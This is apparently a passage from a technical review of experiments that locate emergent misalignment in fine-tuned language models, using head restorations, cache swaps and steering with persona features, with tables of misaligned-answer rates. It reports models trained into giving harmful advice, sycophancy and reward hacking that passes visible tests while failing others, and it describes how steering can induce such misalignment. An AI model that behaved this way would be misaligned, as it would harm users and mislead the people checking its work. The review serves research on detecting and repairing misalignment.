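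When the component is a direction in the residual stream, the matching control is a random direction of the same size. *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment* gives an example with a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing a misalignment direction at layer 24 lowered the misalignment rate from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 21.1%.

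### Five heads in each of three fine-tunes

Haseeb and Tahir followed most of this procedure in October 2026. They used LoRA to train three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. They assembled 69 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They used 50 to choose heads, 10 for intermediate checks and 9 for the final test.

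To rank the heads, they first needed a misalignment direction. They ran each fine-tune on both answers to the 50 prompts and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. The direction at a given layer is the average difference between the two:

v = (1/50) Σᵢ (h̄ᵢ,bad − h̄ᵢ,good)

This direction may also reflect differences in style or content. Haseeb and Tahir chose layer 23 of 36 because the fine-tunes' residual streams there pointed clearly more towards the direction than the base model's. Pushing the medical fine-tune along the direction at that layer raised its misaligned answers from 12 to 17 out of 20.

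They then pasted the fine-tuned output of each of the 368 heads before layer 23 into the base model, one head at a time, and measured how far this turned the stream at the last prompt token towards the direction. They call this score "restoration", although in our terms the swap is a transplant. Single transplants can miss heads that act only in combination, and the ranking left out MLPs and all heads from layer 23 onward. The top five heads are therefore good candidates, but other components could matter more.

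Three heads ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes, two of them in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Random lists would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. However, the lists were not fully independent, because the fine-tunes came from one base model and Haseeb and Tahir used the same prompts and answers for all three. The medical fine-tune had written all the answers.

For the final test, they restored each fine-tune's own five heads at every token and sampled 16 answers to each of the nine prompts, or 144 answers per condition. They repeated this with ten random sets of heads per fine-tune, matched by layer.

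| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, no restoration | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five chosen heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads restored (mean of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Chosen minus no restoration, in points (95% interval) | −16.0 (−27.1 to −5.6) | −38.2 (−50.0 to −25.7) | −30.6 (−42.4 to −19.4) |
| Chosen minus random, in points (95% interval) | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) |
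| Coherent answers out of 144, before and after | 109, 115 | 118, 132 | 113, 132 |

In the finance and sports fine-tunes, restoring the chosen heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers, and restoring random heads removed none. The medical result is weaker because restoring random heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5.4 percentage points, a third of the drop from restoring the chosen heads.

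Each chosen set did better than all ten of its random sets. That alone is modest evidence, because a chosen set that was no better than random would still come first one time in 11. The size of the gaps in finance and sports is more persuasive. Huang could use 1,000 random sets because each set's effect was an average of single-head effects that had already been measured. A joint restoration requires generating new answers for every set, so testing that many would take a lot of compute.

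The number of coherent answers that did not count as misaligned rose from 53 to 82 in the medical fine-tune, from 45 to 114 in finance and from 53 to 116 in sports, so these drops did not come from misaligned answers becoming incoherent.

The check on abilities is much less informative. Haseeb and Tahir gave the models 30 multiple-choice mathematics questions, and the restoration changed each score by at most one point. But the right answer was C on 20 of the questions and B on the other 10. A model that always chose C would score 20, and the three misaligned fine-tunes scored between 20 and 22.

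As a benign control, Haseeb and Tahir restored the five medical heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice. Its preference margin barely moved, from −0.151 to −0.147. In the harmful medical fine-tune, restoring just the three shared heads lowered the margin by 0.057, though on different prompts. Restoring these heads therefore doesn't seem to shift the margin of every medical fine-tune. They did not compare written answers from the benign and harmful fine-tunes on the same prompts.

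### From falling rates to necessity

The lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) is the fraction by which the rate fell:

- medical: (38.9 − 22.9)/38.9 ≈ 0.41
- finance: (50.7 − 12.5)/50.7 ≈ 0.75
- sports: (41.7 − 11.1)/41.7 ≈ 0.73

The upper bound is 1 in all three cases. The lower bounds are exact if the restoration never spoiled a good answer, but it may have. On one of the nine test prompts, restoring the three shared heads moved the preference margin *towards* the bad answer in every fine-tune.

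The bounds are also uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain rates. For the medical fine-tune, dividing the ends of the interval for the drop by 38.9 gives a range of roughly 0.14 to 0.70, even if we treat the original rate as exact.

None of the three sets of heads is a removal set under the 5% cut-off that we used earlier as an example, because between 11% and 23% of the answers were still misaligned.

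Haseeb and Tahir report no transplant test with written answers. They did paste all five heads into the base model together, but they measured only the movement along the misalignment direction:

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between base model and fine-tune | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Movement with the five chosen heads | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Share of the gap | 22% | 48% | 52% |
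| Share with one random set | 4% | 5% | 3% |

We can't tell from this how the base model would have answered. Closing half of the gap might produce half of the misaligned answers, or none if the model has to pass some threshold first. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these heads were necessary for many of the misaligned answers, but it doesn't show whether they are sufficient to produce any.

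### Swapping heads between fine-tunes

The three shared heads might have the same job in each fine-tune, or they might merely be convenient places for training to make different changes. To find out, Haseeb and Tahir copied the outputs of these heads from one fine-tune (the donor) into another. They measured how much of the receiving model's own effect the donor's heads could replace:

recovery = (margin with donor's heads − margin with base heads) / (original margin − margin with base heads)

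A recovery of 0 means that the donor's heads do no more than the base model's, and 1 means they do as much as the receiving model's own. In the finance fine-tune, for example, the average margin was 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with base heads and −0.037 with medical heads.

| Donor | Into medical | Into finance | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 1.10 | | 1.04 |
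| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | |

Only the transfer from medical to finance has an interval that excludes 1 (0.42 to 0.81). The heads therefore seem largely interchangeable, which is hard to explain if they did something different in each fine-tuned model. The medical heads are the weakest donors, which is consistent with their smaller effect in the restoration.

These swaps are not a substitute for a transplant into the base model, because the receiving model keeps all its other fine-tuned components. They also measure preferences between fixed answers to nine prompts, not what the models write. Because of inheritance, the similarity might originate upstream of the three heads, which would then only relay it.

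### Restoring some tokens and not others

A restoration can also cover every layer but only some of the tokens. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues did this in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (NeurIPS 2026). According to Loos and Eberle, Zhao's team took misaligned fine-tunes and replaced the cached keys and values of all tokens before the user's question with those of the base model. This restored alignment, although the fine-tuned weights still processed the question and wrote the answer. The same swap made a fine-tune that had learned to answer tersely write long answers again.

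The tokens before the question are typically a system prompt and some formatting, often identical in every training example. A language model processes text from left to right, so the keys and values of these tokens don't depend on the question. If training changes those keys and values in a way that encourages bad advice, the change is present for questions about any topic. The misbehavior would "piggyback" on these tokens from the training topic to others, which would explain why narrow training has such broad effects.

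Loos and Eberle's own restorations gave similar results. When they restored the cache for all prompt tokens except the last, misalignment fell from 5–8% to 0% in LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Misalignment of up to 2% remained in versions where training had changed all the weights. In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment also fell when the prompt representations came from the base model.

However, a restoration that works on a model trained with small training steps may fail on one trained with larger steps to do the same thing. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German at several learning rates, which set the step size. Restoring the base model's cache eliminated the German answers in models trained at rates up to 0.00001, but 64% of answers were still German at ten times that rate and 86% at twenty times. The trend for misalignment was similar but less clear.

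In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which tokens matter. They propose that a chat model has a default persona that influences its behavior under any system prompt. Training under a system prompt that evokes a persona close to this default should then affect behavior under all prompts, while training under an unusual one should have an effect more limited to that prompt. They made 120 fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under various system prompts. The further a prompt's internal representation was from the default before training, the more the learned behavior stayed confined to that prompt (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59).

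They then restored the residual stream one layer at a time, either at the system prompt and the formatting after it, or at the *assistant header*, which is the formatting between the question and the answer. They did this both for a learned habit of mentioning goblins and for learned reward hacking, in which the model writes code that passes the tests it can see but fails others.

When a fine-tuned model mentioned goblins under only one system prompt, restoring the system prompt had a large effect and restoring the header had little. When a model mentioned goblins under many system prompts, restoring the header had the larger effect. Reward hacking depended mostly on the header, though the system prompt mattered more in fine-tunes where the hacking had spread less. In a Qwen3-4B fine-tune trained as "a helpful assistant", restoring the header at layer 16 lowered reward hacking from 72% to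 46%, so PN is at least 0.36.

Restorations in the first nine layers or the last 16 had no effect on reward hacking, but training may still have changed those layers. After an early restoration, later fine-tuned layers can write the change back into the stream. After a late one, later tokens can still read the fine-tuned keys and values from earlier layers at the restored positions. Restoring the whole cache at those positions prevents both, so it is a stronger test.

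The two papers' results on emergent misalignment seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the misbehavior needs both the tokens before the question and the assistant header. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with an arbitrary number in the system prompt, 57% of its answers to general questions were misaligned when the number was present, and 49% were misaligned under other system prompts. Since the misalignment spreads so easily across system prompts, it should depend on the assistant header, by analogy with goblins. Yet the Piggyback experiment ended it by restoring only tokens before the question. A need for both would also fit the Qwen fine-tunes in which Loos and Eberle found the cache before the last prompt token necessary but not sufficient, since that last token belongs to the header. Zhao and colleagues report no header restorations for misalignment,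 so the idea remains untested.

### False cures and partial cures

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, saw a coherence floor create a false cure when a misaligned persona was added to the activations of a healthy Qwen model. As the addition grew stronger, the measured misalignment rate rose to 45% and then fell. It fell because few answers were still coherent, but 87% of those were misaligned, so the model had not recovered.

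One remedy is to recompute the rates using only items that pass the coherence check in both conditions. When Domingues and colleagues did this for 752 comparisons, the results hardly changed, but recomputing the rates requires no further scoring. Another remedy is to screen for damage during the search. The search that produced a 17-head repair in *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* rejects a component if adding it to the set lowers the score on unrelated science questions too much.

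Too few prompts can make an uncertain result look firm. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error. Haseeb and Tahir's bootstrap over prompts accounts for this, but it works poorly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* and found that both standard and bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Even with 100 independent questions, a standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

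The shared-heads study used only nine prompts, so its intervals are probably too narrow. This hardly matters for the finance and sports fine-tunes, where the intervals stay about 20 points or more from zero. But for the medical fine-tune, the interval for the difference from random heads comes within 1.7 points of zero, so a wider interval could easily include zero.

Choosing components and testing them on the same prompts exaggerates their effect. Suppose none of 368 heads has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best-looking head would still appear to lower misbehavior by about 6 points. On new prompts, its apparent effect would be zero on average. Haseeb and Tahir avoid this problem by using separate prompts for the final test.

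Finally, if restoring components only partly removes a misbehavior, one cannot say that the misbehavior "needs" them. In the medical fine-tune, 33 of the original 56 misaligned answers remained, or at least as many new ones replaced any of the 33 that disappeared. It is accurate to say that at least 41% of the bad answers to these prompts depended on the five heads, with the uncertainty given above.

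Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from an already misaligned fine-tune while it generated answers, which eliminated 36% of the misalignment. The rest might have come from other parts of the network, or the intervention might have been too weak. If restoring attention heads also leaves some misalignment, a researcher could investigate why by restoring the top 10, 20 and 40 heads as well, each time with random sets of the same size. If the misalignment rate levels off well above the base model's, the remaining causes probably lie outside the ranked heads, for instance in the MLPs.

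## Running the transplant test

A transplant puts fine-tuned values into the base model. It needs almost the same code as a restoration, but its results are harder to interpret. A transplant can fail because it leaves out another component that the chosen ones need, and it can succeed because it pushes the base model further than fine-tuning did.

### The procedure

1. Choose the components on one group of prompts and keep another group for the test. If a restoration has already found a removal set, include at least one of its members, since every installing set overlaps it when *f* is monotone.
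2. Count the bad answers from both models without any swap. The base model's rate is the floor, and the fine-tune's rate is what a complete transplant would reach.
3. Transplant all the components together. The base model should now behave like the fine-tune. If it doesn't, the code is wrong or the swap leaves something out.
4. Transplant the chosen components, keeping both models on the same text if the swap copies activations.
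5. If the component is a direction, measure how much of it fine-tuning added, and add that amount.
6. Have a judge score the written answers, and run the same controls as for a restoration: random components or directions, a benign fine-tune, and counts of incoherent answers and refusals.

A transplant search should usually begin with a large set of components and shrink it, although a restoration search can begin with single components. If the misbehavior requires ten heads together, every transplant of nine or fewer fails, so a researcher who tries only small sets can't learn which heads matter.

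Showing that a transplant has failed also takes a lot of data. The base model usually gives no bad answers, so the rate of bad answers after the transplant is the probability of sufficiency (PS). If none of *n* independent answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In the earlier example, 400 answers to eight questions were equivalent to only about 37 independent ones, which puts the limit near 8%. If the fine-tuned model misbehaves 7% of the time, a transplant that produced no bad answers in that sample could still have transferred the full effect.

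### Persona features

Many of the reported successes involve directions in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called features or latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, so the features it found existed before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice.

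They narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned fine-tunes on 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these to GPT-4o at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation.
3. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they kept the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

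Ten features remained. The most effective one is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that give the model a persona, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned fine-tunes made them less misaligned. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm.

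No single feature was sufficient to reproduce the full pattern of a fine-tune's misbehavior, though a feature could be sufficient for part of it. The toxic persona feature, for instance, increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes those whose activity fell most, many of which relate to explaining things and giving advice. Adding the strongest of them back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned fine-tune, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the features that best repaired the fine-tunes produced little misalignment when suppressed in the original GPT-4o, so they behave like removal sets that are not installing sets.

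A simple sum could explain both results. Suppose the model misbehaves when a total reaches 5, and fine-tuning raises that total from 0 to 6, adding 4 by strengthening a persona feature and 2 by weakening an assistant feature. Restoring either feature to its base-model level brings the total below 5. Transplanting either change alone into the base model gives 4 or 2, which is too low to cause misbehavior. But if a researcher adds the persona feature at twice its fine-tuned strength, the total reaches 8 and the base model misbehaves. Steering with a feature can therefore cause misbehavior even when transplanting it at its fine-tuned strength would not.

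### Features that outdo the fine-tune

In some experiments, adding one feature produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They picked about 30 features per model, based on how fine-tuning had changed their activity and on descriptions of what activates them. They then added each feature to a well-behaved version of the model and recorded the highest misalignment rate at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. About one feature in five produced misalignment.

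| Model | Misaligned answers in the three fine-tunes | Misaligned answers with the best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |

The Gemma 3 feature that worked best for steering the model toward misalignment is active on attempts to put the model into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it produced nearly twice as much misalignment as the most misaligned fine-tune of that model, most likely because the researchers added much more of the feature than fine-tuning had. But it ranked between 87th and 120th in the three domains when features were ordered by how much fine-tuning had strengthened them. Across all four models, how much a feature changed in fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering.

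Another Gemma 3 feature is active on justifications of lethal force. Adding it made 12.5% of answers misaligned, but it was *less* active in the model trained on bad security advice than in the one trained on good security advice. Copying the misaligned model's value into the well-behaved one would therefore weaken the feature. The steering result shows that strengthening this feature can make Gemma 3 misbehave, but it can't explain why the model trained on bad security advice misbehaves.

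Vetter and colleagues did rule out the possibility that any strong steering has this effect. In three of the models, they steered with 50 features chosen at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. The highest coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less for these random features, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected ones. This control shows that the choice of direction matters, but it doesn't test whether the steering strength is realistic.

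The features that produced the most misalignment were not always the best at suppressing it, so a feature's strength in one direction of the test is a poor guide to its strength in the other. Subtracting the top features of Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign the fine-tunes across domains, whereas subtracting another Gemma 2 feature, related to megalomaniacal declarations, brought misalignment close to 1% in all three domains. Subtracting the "evil mode" feature from the Gemma 3 fine-tunes lowered misalignment from 35% to 5% in the medical one but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one.

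### A direction shared by several fine-tunes

A direction can also come from average activations. Anna Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues review, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, then subtracted the fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from other misaligned fine-tunes made them more aligned.

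The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. Adding the direction to the original model at any single layer from 12 to 31 (of 48) also produced misalignment, at rates of up to 50% in the middle layers. These rates count only answers the judge considered coherent. Here too, the steered model was misaligned far more often than the fine-tuned one, so the added vector was probably larger than the shift that fine-tuning produces.

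In a smaller medical fine-tune, removing one direction at every layer lowered misalignment from about 11% to 1%. Removing the same direction also lowered misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a fine-tune that had far more trainable weights and was trained on extreme-sports advice. The two fine-tunes therefore seem to share a representation of misalignment. However, removing a direction is a harsher intervention than restoring the base model's value along it, because removal sets the residual stream's component along that direction to zero.

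A transplant can have a small effect when the models are less closely related. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a persona direction between Qwen2.5 models that shared only their pretraining. The receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Random directions therefore account for more than a third of the 2.83%. In the other test, removing a model's own persona direction roughly halved the misbehavior.

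### Natural doses and larger ones

When a researcher copies a head's output or its weights, the dose is right automatically. With a direction, the researcher has to choose it. The *natural dose* of a direction d is how much further the fine-tune's residual stream extends along d than the base model's, averaged over tokens:

δ = average of (d·h* − d·h)

Here h* is the stream in the fine-tune and h is the stream in the base model on the same text. Suppose a typical activation has a length of 100 and the natural dose is 8. A steering strength of 0.4, as a fraction of that length, adds 40, or five times the natural dose. Studies usually report strength relative to the length of an activation or of the feature's vector, so readers can't compare it with the natural dose unless the study also reports δ.

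Matching δ keeps the two tests comparable. Let m be a continuous score for misbehavior. For a small δ, a transplant raises the base model's score by about δ times the slope of m in the base model, and a restoration lowers the fine-tune's score by about δ times the slope in the fine-tune. The interaction contrast is then roughly

I ≈ δ × (slope in the fine-tune − slope in the base model).

If the base model is on a flat part of the curve and the fine-tuned model is on a steep part, the restoration works but the transplant fails. Pushing by five times δ tests a part of the curve that neither model reaches on its own.

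*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) makes a related distinction within a single model. A gradient method finds features that *could* push the model towards an answer, while attribution looks for those that *did*. Attribution multiplies the gradient by how far the feature's activity is from its usual level, so a feature at its usual level scores zero, however strongly the model would respond to a change in it.

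Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared misaligned and aligned completions in 35 pairs from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 features whose activity had changed most. One feature, which they call "provocative", increased misalignment by 53% in a separate model that had shown none.

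Researchers can steer at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times δ, with a random direction at each strength for comparison, and report all the results. If misbehavior appears at 1 times δ, the direction is sufficient in the base model. If it appears only at 8 times δ, the base model can express the misbehavior, but fine-tuning must have relied on something else as well. Sometimes an injected direction produces no misbehavior, as with the medical direction in the next section.

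Even with the right average dose, steering only approximates the fine-tune, because it adds the same amount at every token, while fine-tuning may move the stream far along d at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Copying the fine-tune's value at each token, with the earlier formula for swapping a single direction, avoids this problem.

### Training only one layer or one matrix

A small part of the network can also be sufficient in the sense that training it alone teaches the model the misbehavior. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, applying LoRA to one layer at a time. Training layer 21 or 41 produced strong emergent misalignment, layer 31 a moderate amount, and layer 51 almost none.

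The adapter can be even smaller. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on one weight matrix, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it with a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B. At rank 1, the matrix A has one row and B has one column, so Ax is a single number and the layer's output is

y = Wx + (Ax)B.

If W is the matrix that writes an MLP's output to the residual stream, the adapter can only change the stream along the fixed direction B, by an amount that varies from token to token. The adapter is in effect a learned steering vector with a learned rule for when to apply it.

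If fine-tuning changes only one matrix, both patching tests succeed by construction. Copying that matrix's fine-tuned weights into the base model reproduces the fine-tune, and restoring the original weights in the fine-tune recovers the base model. The tests therefore can't show which matrix would matter if training could change all of them. Layers 21 and 41 can each learn the misbehavior alone, but a fine-tune that trains every layer may spread the change over many layers, or make most of it in layers other than these two.

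Single-layer fine-tunes offer a good test of steering vectors because everything after the trained layer still has its base weights. Copying that layer's complete output into the base model would therefore reproduce the fine-tune exactly. Researchers who trained single layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B tried a simpler method. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations on an unrelated task and added the average to the original model. To get serious misalignment, they had to multiply it by 150 at layer 21, by 35 at layer 31 and by 20 at layer 41. Even then, the steered models were less coherent than fine-tunes with a similar amount of misalignment.

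The complete change at the layer is sufficient, so averaging must have removed whatever was missing at the natural dose. The fine-tune may change activations more on particular tokens, or in different directions for different questions. Averaging over an unrelated task may also have made the average too small, if the fine-tune changes activations more on questions that bring out the misbehavior.

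Two different directions can both produce misalignment. Soligo and colleagues found that the B vector of a rank-1 adapter was almost perpendicular to their averaged direction at the same layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). The effects of adding the two directions were more alike in later layers, where their similarity reached 0.42. Removing the averaged direction from B reduced misalignment by 30%, and removing that direction from the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%. Finding one direction that produces the misbehavior therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning uses that direction, or that no other direction would work.

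### Transplanting the KV cache

Loos and Eberle ran transplants and restorations side by side for 12 behaviors in three models. They swapped the KV cache, whose contents come directly from the other model, so the strength of the intervention is always one that occurs naturally.

They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of 12 tasks:

- *Conventions:* answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the final number.
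- *Dispositions:* emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, and sycophancy, in which the model endorses a user's false claims.
- *Capabilities:* turning shipping records into a structured format, parsing sentences into a formal notation, and converting Georgian or Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

For each behavior, they swapped three amounts of the cache.

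| Coverage | Cache that comes from the other model |
|---|---|
| Prompt except its last token | The system prompt, the question and the formatting, apart from the final formatting token |
| Whole prompt | The same, plus the final formatting token |
| All tokens | The whole prompt and the answer written so far |

At every level, the receiving model processes the current token with its own weights and chooses the next one. When the swap covers the whole prompt, both models process the last prompt token. The receiving model chooses the first token of the answer using its own computation, and the other model's keys and values for the last prompt token then go into the cache for later tokens to read. Including the last prompt token in the swap can therefore affect only the second and later tokens of the answer.

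In Qwen3.5, 24 of the 32 attention layers keep a fixed-size running summary instead of separate keys and values for each token. Loos and Eberle swapped the summary for these layers.

The conventions generally transferred well to the base model, and the dispositions transferred substantially when the swap covered the whole prompt or all tokens. For example, the Qwen2.5 fine-tune trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model never did. With the fine-tune's cache for all tokens, the base model gave them 4.8% of the time, two thirds of the fine-tune's rate. The structured-format and parsing skills did not transfer, and the phonetic skills transferred only partly.

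These misalignment rates are low partly because answers counted as misaligned only if they scored at least 4 for evil on a strict five-point scale. If restoring the cache for all tokens leaves no misaligned answers, as restoring it for only the prompt did in the LoRA fine-tunes, the interaction contrast for the medical misalignment is 7.2 − 0 − 4.8 + 0 = 2.4 percentage points. That would suggest that a little of the misalignment comes from the cache and the fine-tuned weights that generate the answer acting together, but at such low rates the difference could also be noise.

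### The four outcomes for the cache

Loos and Eberle sort the behaviors by whether the fine-tuned model's cache is enough to produce them in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model needs that cache to produce them.

| | The fine-tune depends on its cache | The fine-tune does not depend on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| The cache is enough in the base model | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy, and step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
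| The cache is not enough | Misalignment in Qwen, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Structured records, parsing, Georgian and Hungarian phonetics |

Some behaviors fit their cell only roughly. In Qwen2.5, the cache made the base model write in lowercase only about 48% of the time, and the reverse swap also moved the behavior only partway. That looks more like addition than a behavior located entirely in the cache. Step-by-step reasoning in Llama appears to be a case of redundancy, but the base model already reasoned step by step fairly often, and that tendency may have kept the behavior going without the fine-tuned cache.

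The capabilities did not transfer, so the cache is not merely a bottleneck that would pass both tests for any behavior.

The base model's existing abilities probably explain much of the pattern. An instruction to answer in German also works through the cache, since later tokens read the instruction's keys and values. The fine-tuned cache may similarly prompt the base model to use a skill it already has. But the structured-records task requires field names and codes that appear only in the training data, so the base model has no such skill to use. Misalignment does transfer, which suggests that the base model could already misbehave in this way. This fits the finding that persona features exist before fine-tuning.

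Loos and Eberle's result describes what ordinary fine-tuning happens to put in the cache, not a hard limit on what a cache can hold. They cite experiments in which researchers optimized cached keys and values for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning.

### The last prompt token

In Qwen, the key-value cache is enough to produce misalignment if it includes the last prompt token. Without that token's keys and values, misalignment requires both the cache and the fine-tuned weights.

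To see where such jumps occur, Loos and Eberle extended the swapped cache one token at a time. After swapping the first *k* tokens, they measured how far the receiving model's next-token probabilities were from those of the base model (D_base) and of the fine-tune (D_ft), and computed

s(k) = D_base / (D_ft + D_base).

The patched model scores 0 if it predicts the same next tokens as the base model, and 1 if it predicts the same next tokens as the fine-tuned model.

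In Qwen2.5, the transplant score rose during the system prompt for several behaviors, including misalignment from the financial and sports data. It stayed mostly flat across the user's question, then jumped at the formatting tokens before the answer, especially the last one. That final jump was large for the dispositions and moderate for most conventions. The influential tokens were the same in every training example, as expected under the piggyback hypothesis.

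Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these experiments. For conventions and dispositions, the transplant score was only 0.02–0.17 at the end of the user's question, and nearly all the change came from the last few formatting tokens. In the opposite direction, the fine-tune's predictions hardly changed until the base model's cache covered those tokens. On this measure, restoring only the tokens before the question, as in the Piggyback experiment, would have had very little effect. So the prompt positions that carry a behavior seem to depend on which fixed tokens the prompt format provides.

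### How training changes the result

Changing the learning rate or the type of fine-tuning can also move a behavior to a different cell of the table. The table adds results for full fine-tuning to Loos and Eberle's LoRA results for Qwen2.5 models trained to answer in German. It shows how often the models still answered in German after the cache was restored for all prompt tokens except the last.

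| Type of fine-tuning | Learning rate | Answers still in German |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | 0% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 64% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% |
| Full | 0.000001 | 0% |
| Full | 0.00001 | 60–62% |
| Full | 0.00002 | 92% |
| Full | 0.00003 | 97% |

Full fine-tuning behaves like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. Removing the low-rank limit on the matrices that LoRA trains gave results close to full fine-tuning's, so the difference comes from the kind of update rather than from which weights can change. A higher LoRA rank also left more German answers after the restoration, but only at higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.00005, the share of German answers was 10–17% for ranks up to 8 and 65% for rank 512.

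The transplant was less sensitive to the learning rate. Across this range of LoRA learning rates, the fine-tuned cache made the base model answer in German 78–97% of the time. At low learning rates, the cache is therefore both an installing set and a removal set. At higher rates, it is still an installing set but no longer a removal set, because the fine-tuned weights can also produce German without it.

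At the highest learning rates for full fine-tuning, the transplant also began to fail. The fine-tunes answered in German 97–100% of the time, but with their cache, the base model did so only 72% of the time at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 21% at 0.00003. By then, the behavior depended mostly on the weights used to generate the answer. The same behavior in the same model had moved through three of the four cells as the learning rate increased, so a claim that German "is in the cache" applies only to a particular way of training the model.

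The evidence for misalignment is weaker. With LoRA, more of it tended to remain after restoration at higher learning rates, but the intervals were wide. In Qwen2.5 and Llama models fully fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00001, restoring the prompt cache removed most of the misalignment. But transplanting the fine-tuned cache into the base model produced at most 1% misaligned answers, even with the last prompt token included, compared with 5–8% in the fine-tuned models. The cache was necessary for most of the misalignment but far from sufficient. This looks like conjunction, whereas German was already largely redundant at the same learning rate.

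## A case where repair worked and installation failed

In 2026 an experimenter on the forum LessWrong took a model that gave bad medical advice and made it safe by copying in the outputs of 17 attention heads from its base model. The experimenter also tried to make the base model give bad advice by adding a single direction to its residual stream, but this mostly failed. The experimenter concluded that the misbehavior is easy to remove and hard to install. However, the two tests used different components, and the failed one used only 15 questions, so they don't rule out other explanations.

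### The search for 17 heads

The two fine-tunes, a Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama-3.1-8B, came from a public collection of models trained with LoRA on bad medical advice. The Qwen model has 784 heads. The experimenter also cut each layer's 18,944 MLP neurons into eight slices, which added 224 units and made 1,008 in total. The search for units to restore had four steps:

1. Rank all 1,008 units by how much the LoRA adapter changed them, and keep 200. This requires no runs of the model.
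2. Restore each of the 200 alone and measure how far the fine-tune moves towards the safe option on multiple-choice medical questions. Keep only the units that stand far above the rest.
3. Score the survivors on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch units whose restoration damages the model.
4. Build up a set one unit at a time, best first. Keep a unit if the medical score improves and the science score stays above a limit.

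The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. The experimenter then tested the repair on 36 new medical questions. A language model rated the written answers, with no label showing which condition each came from.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tune, 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
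| Fine-tune, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tune, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tune, instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

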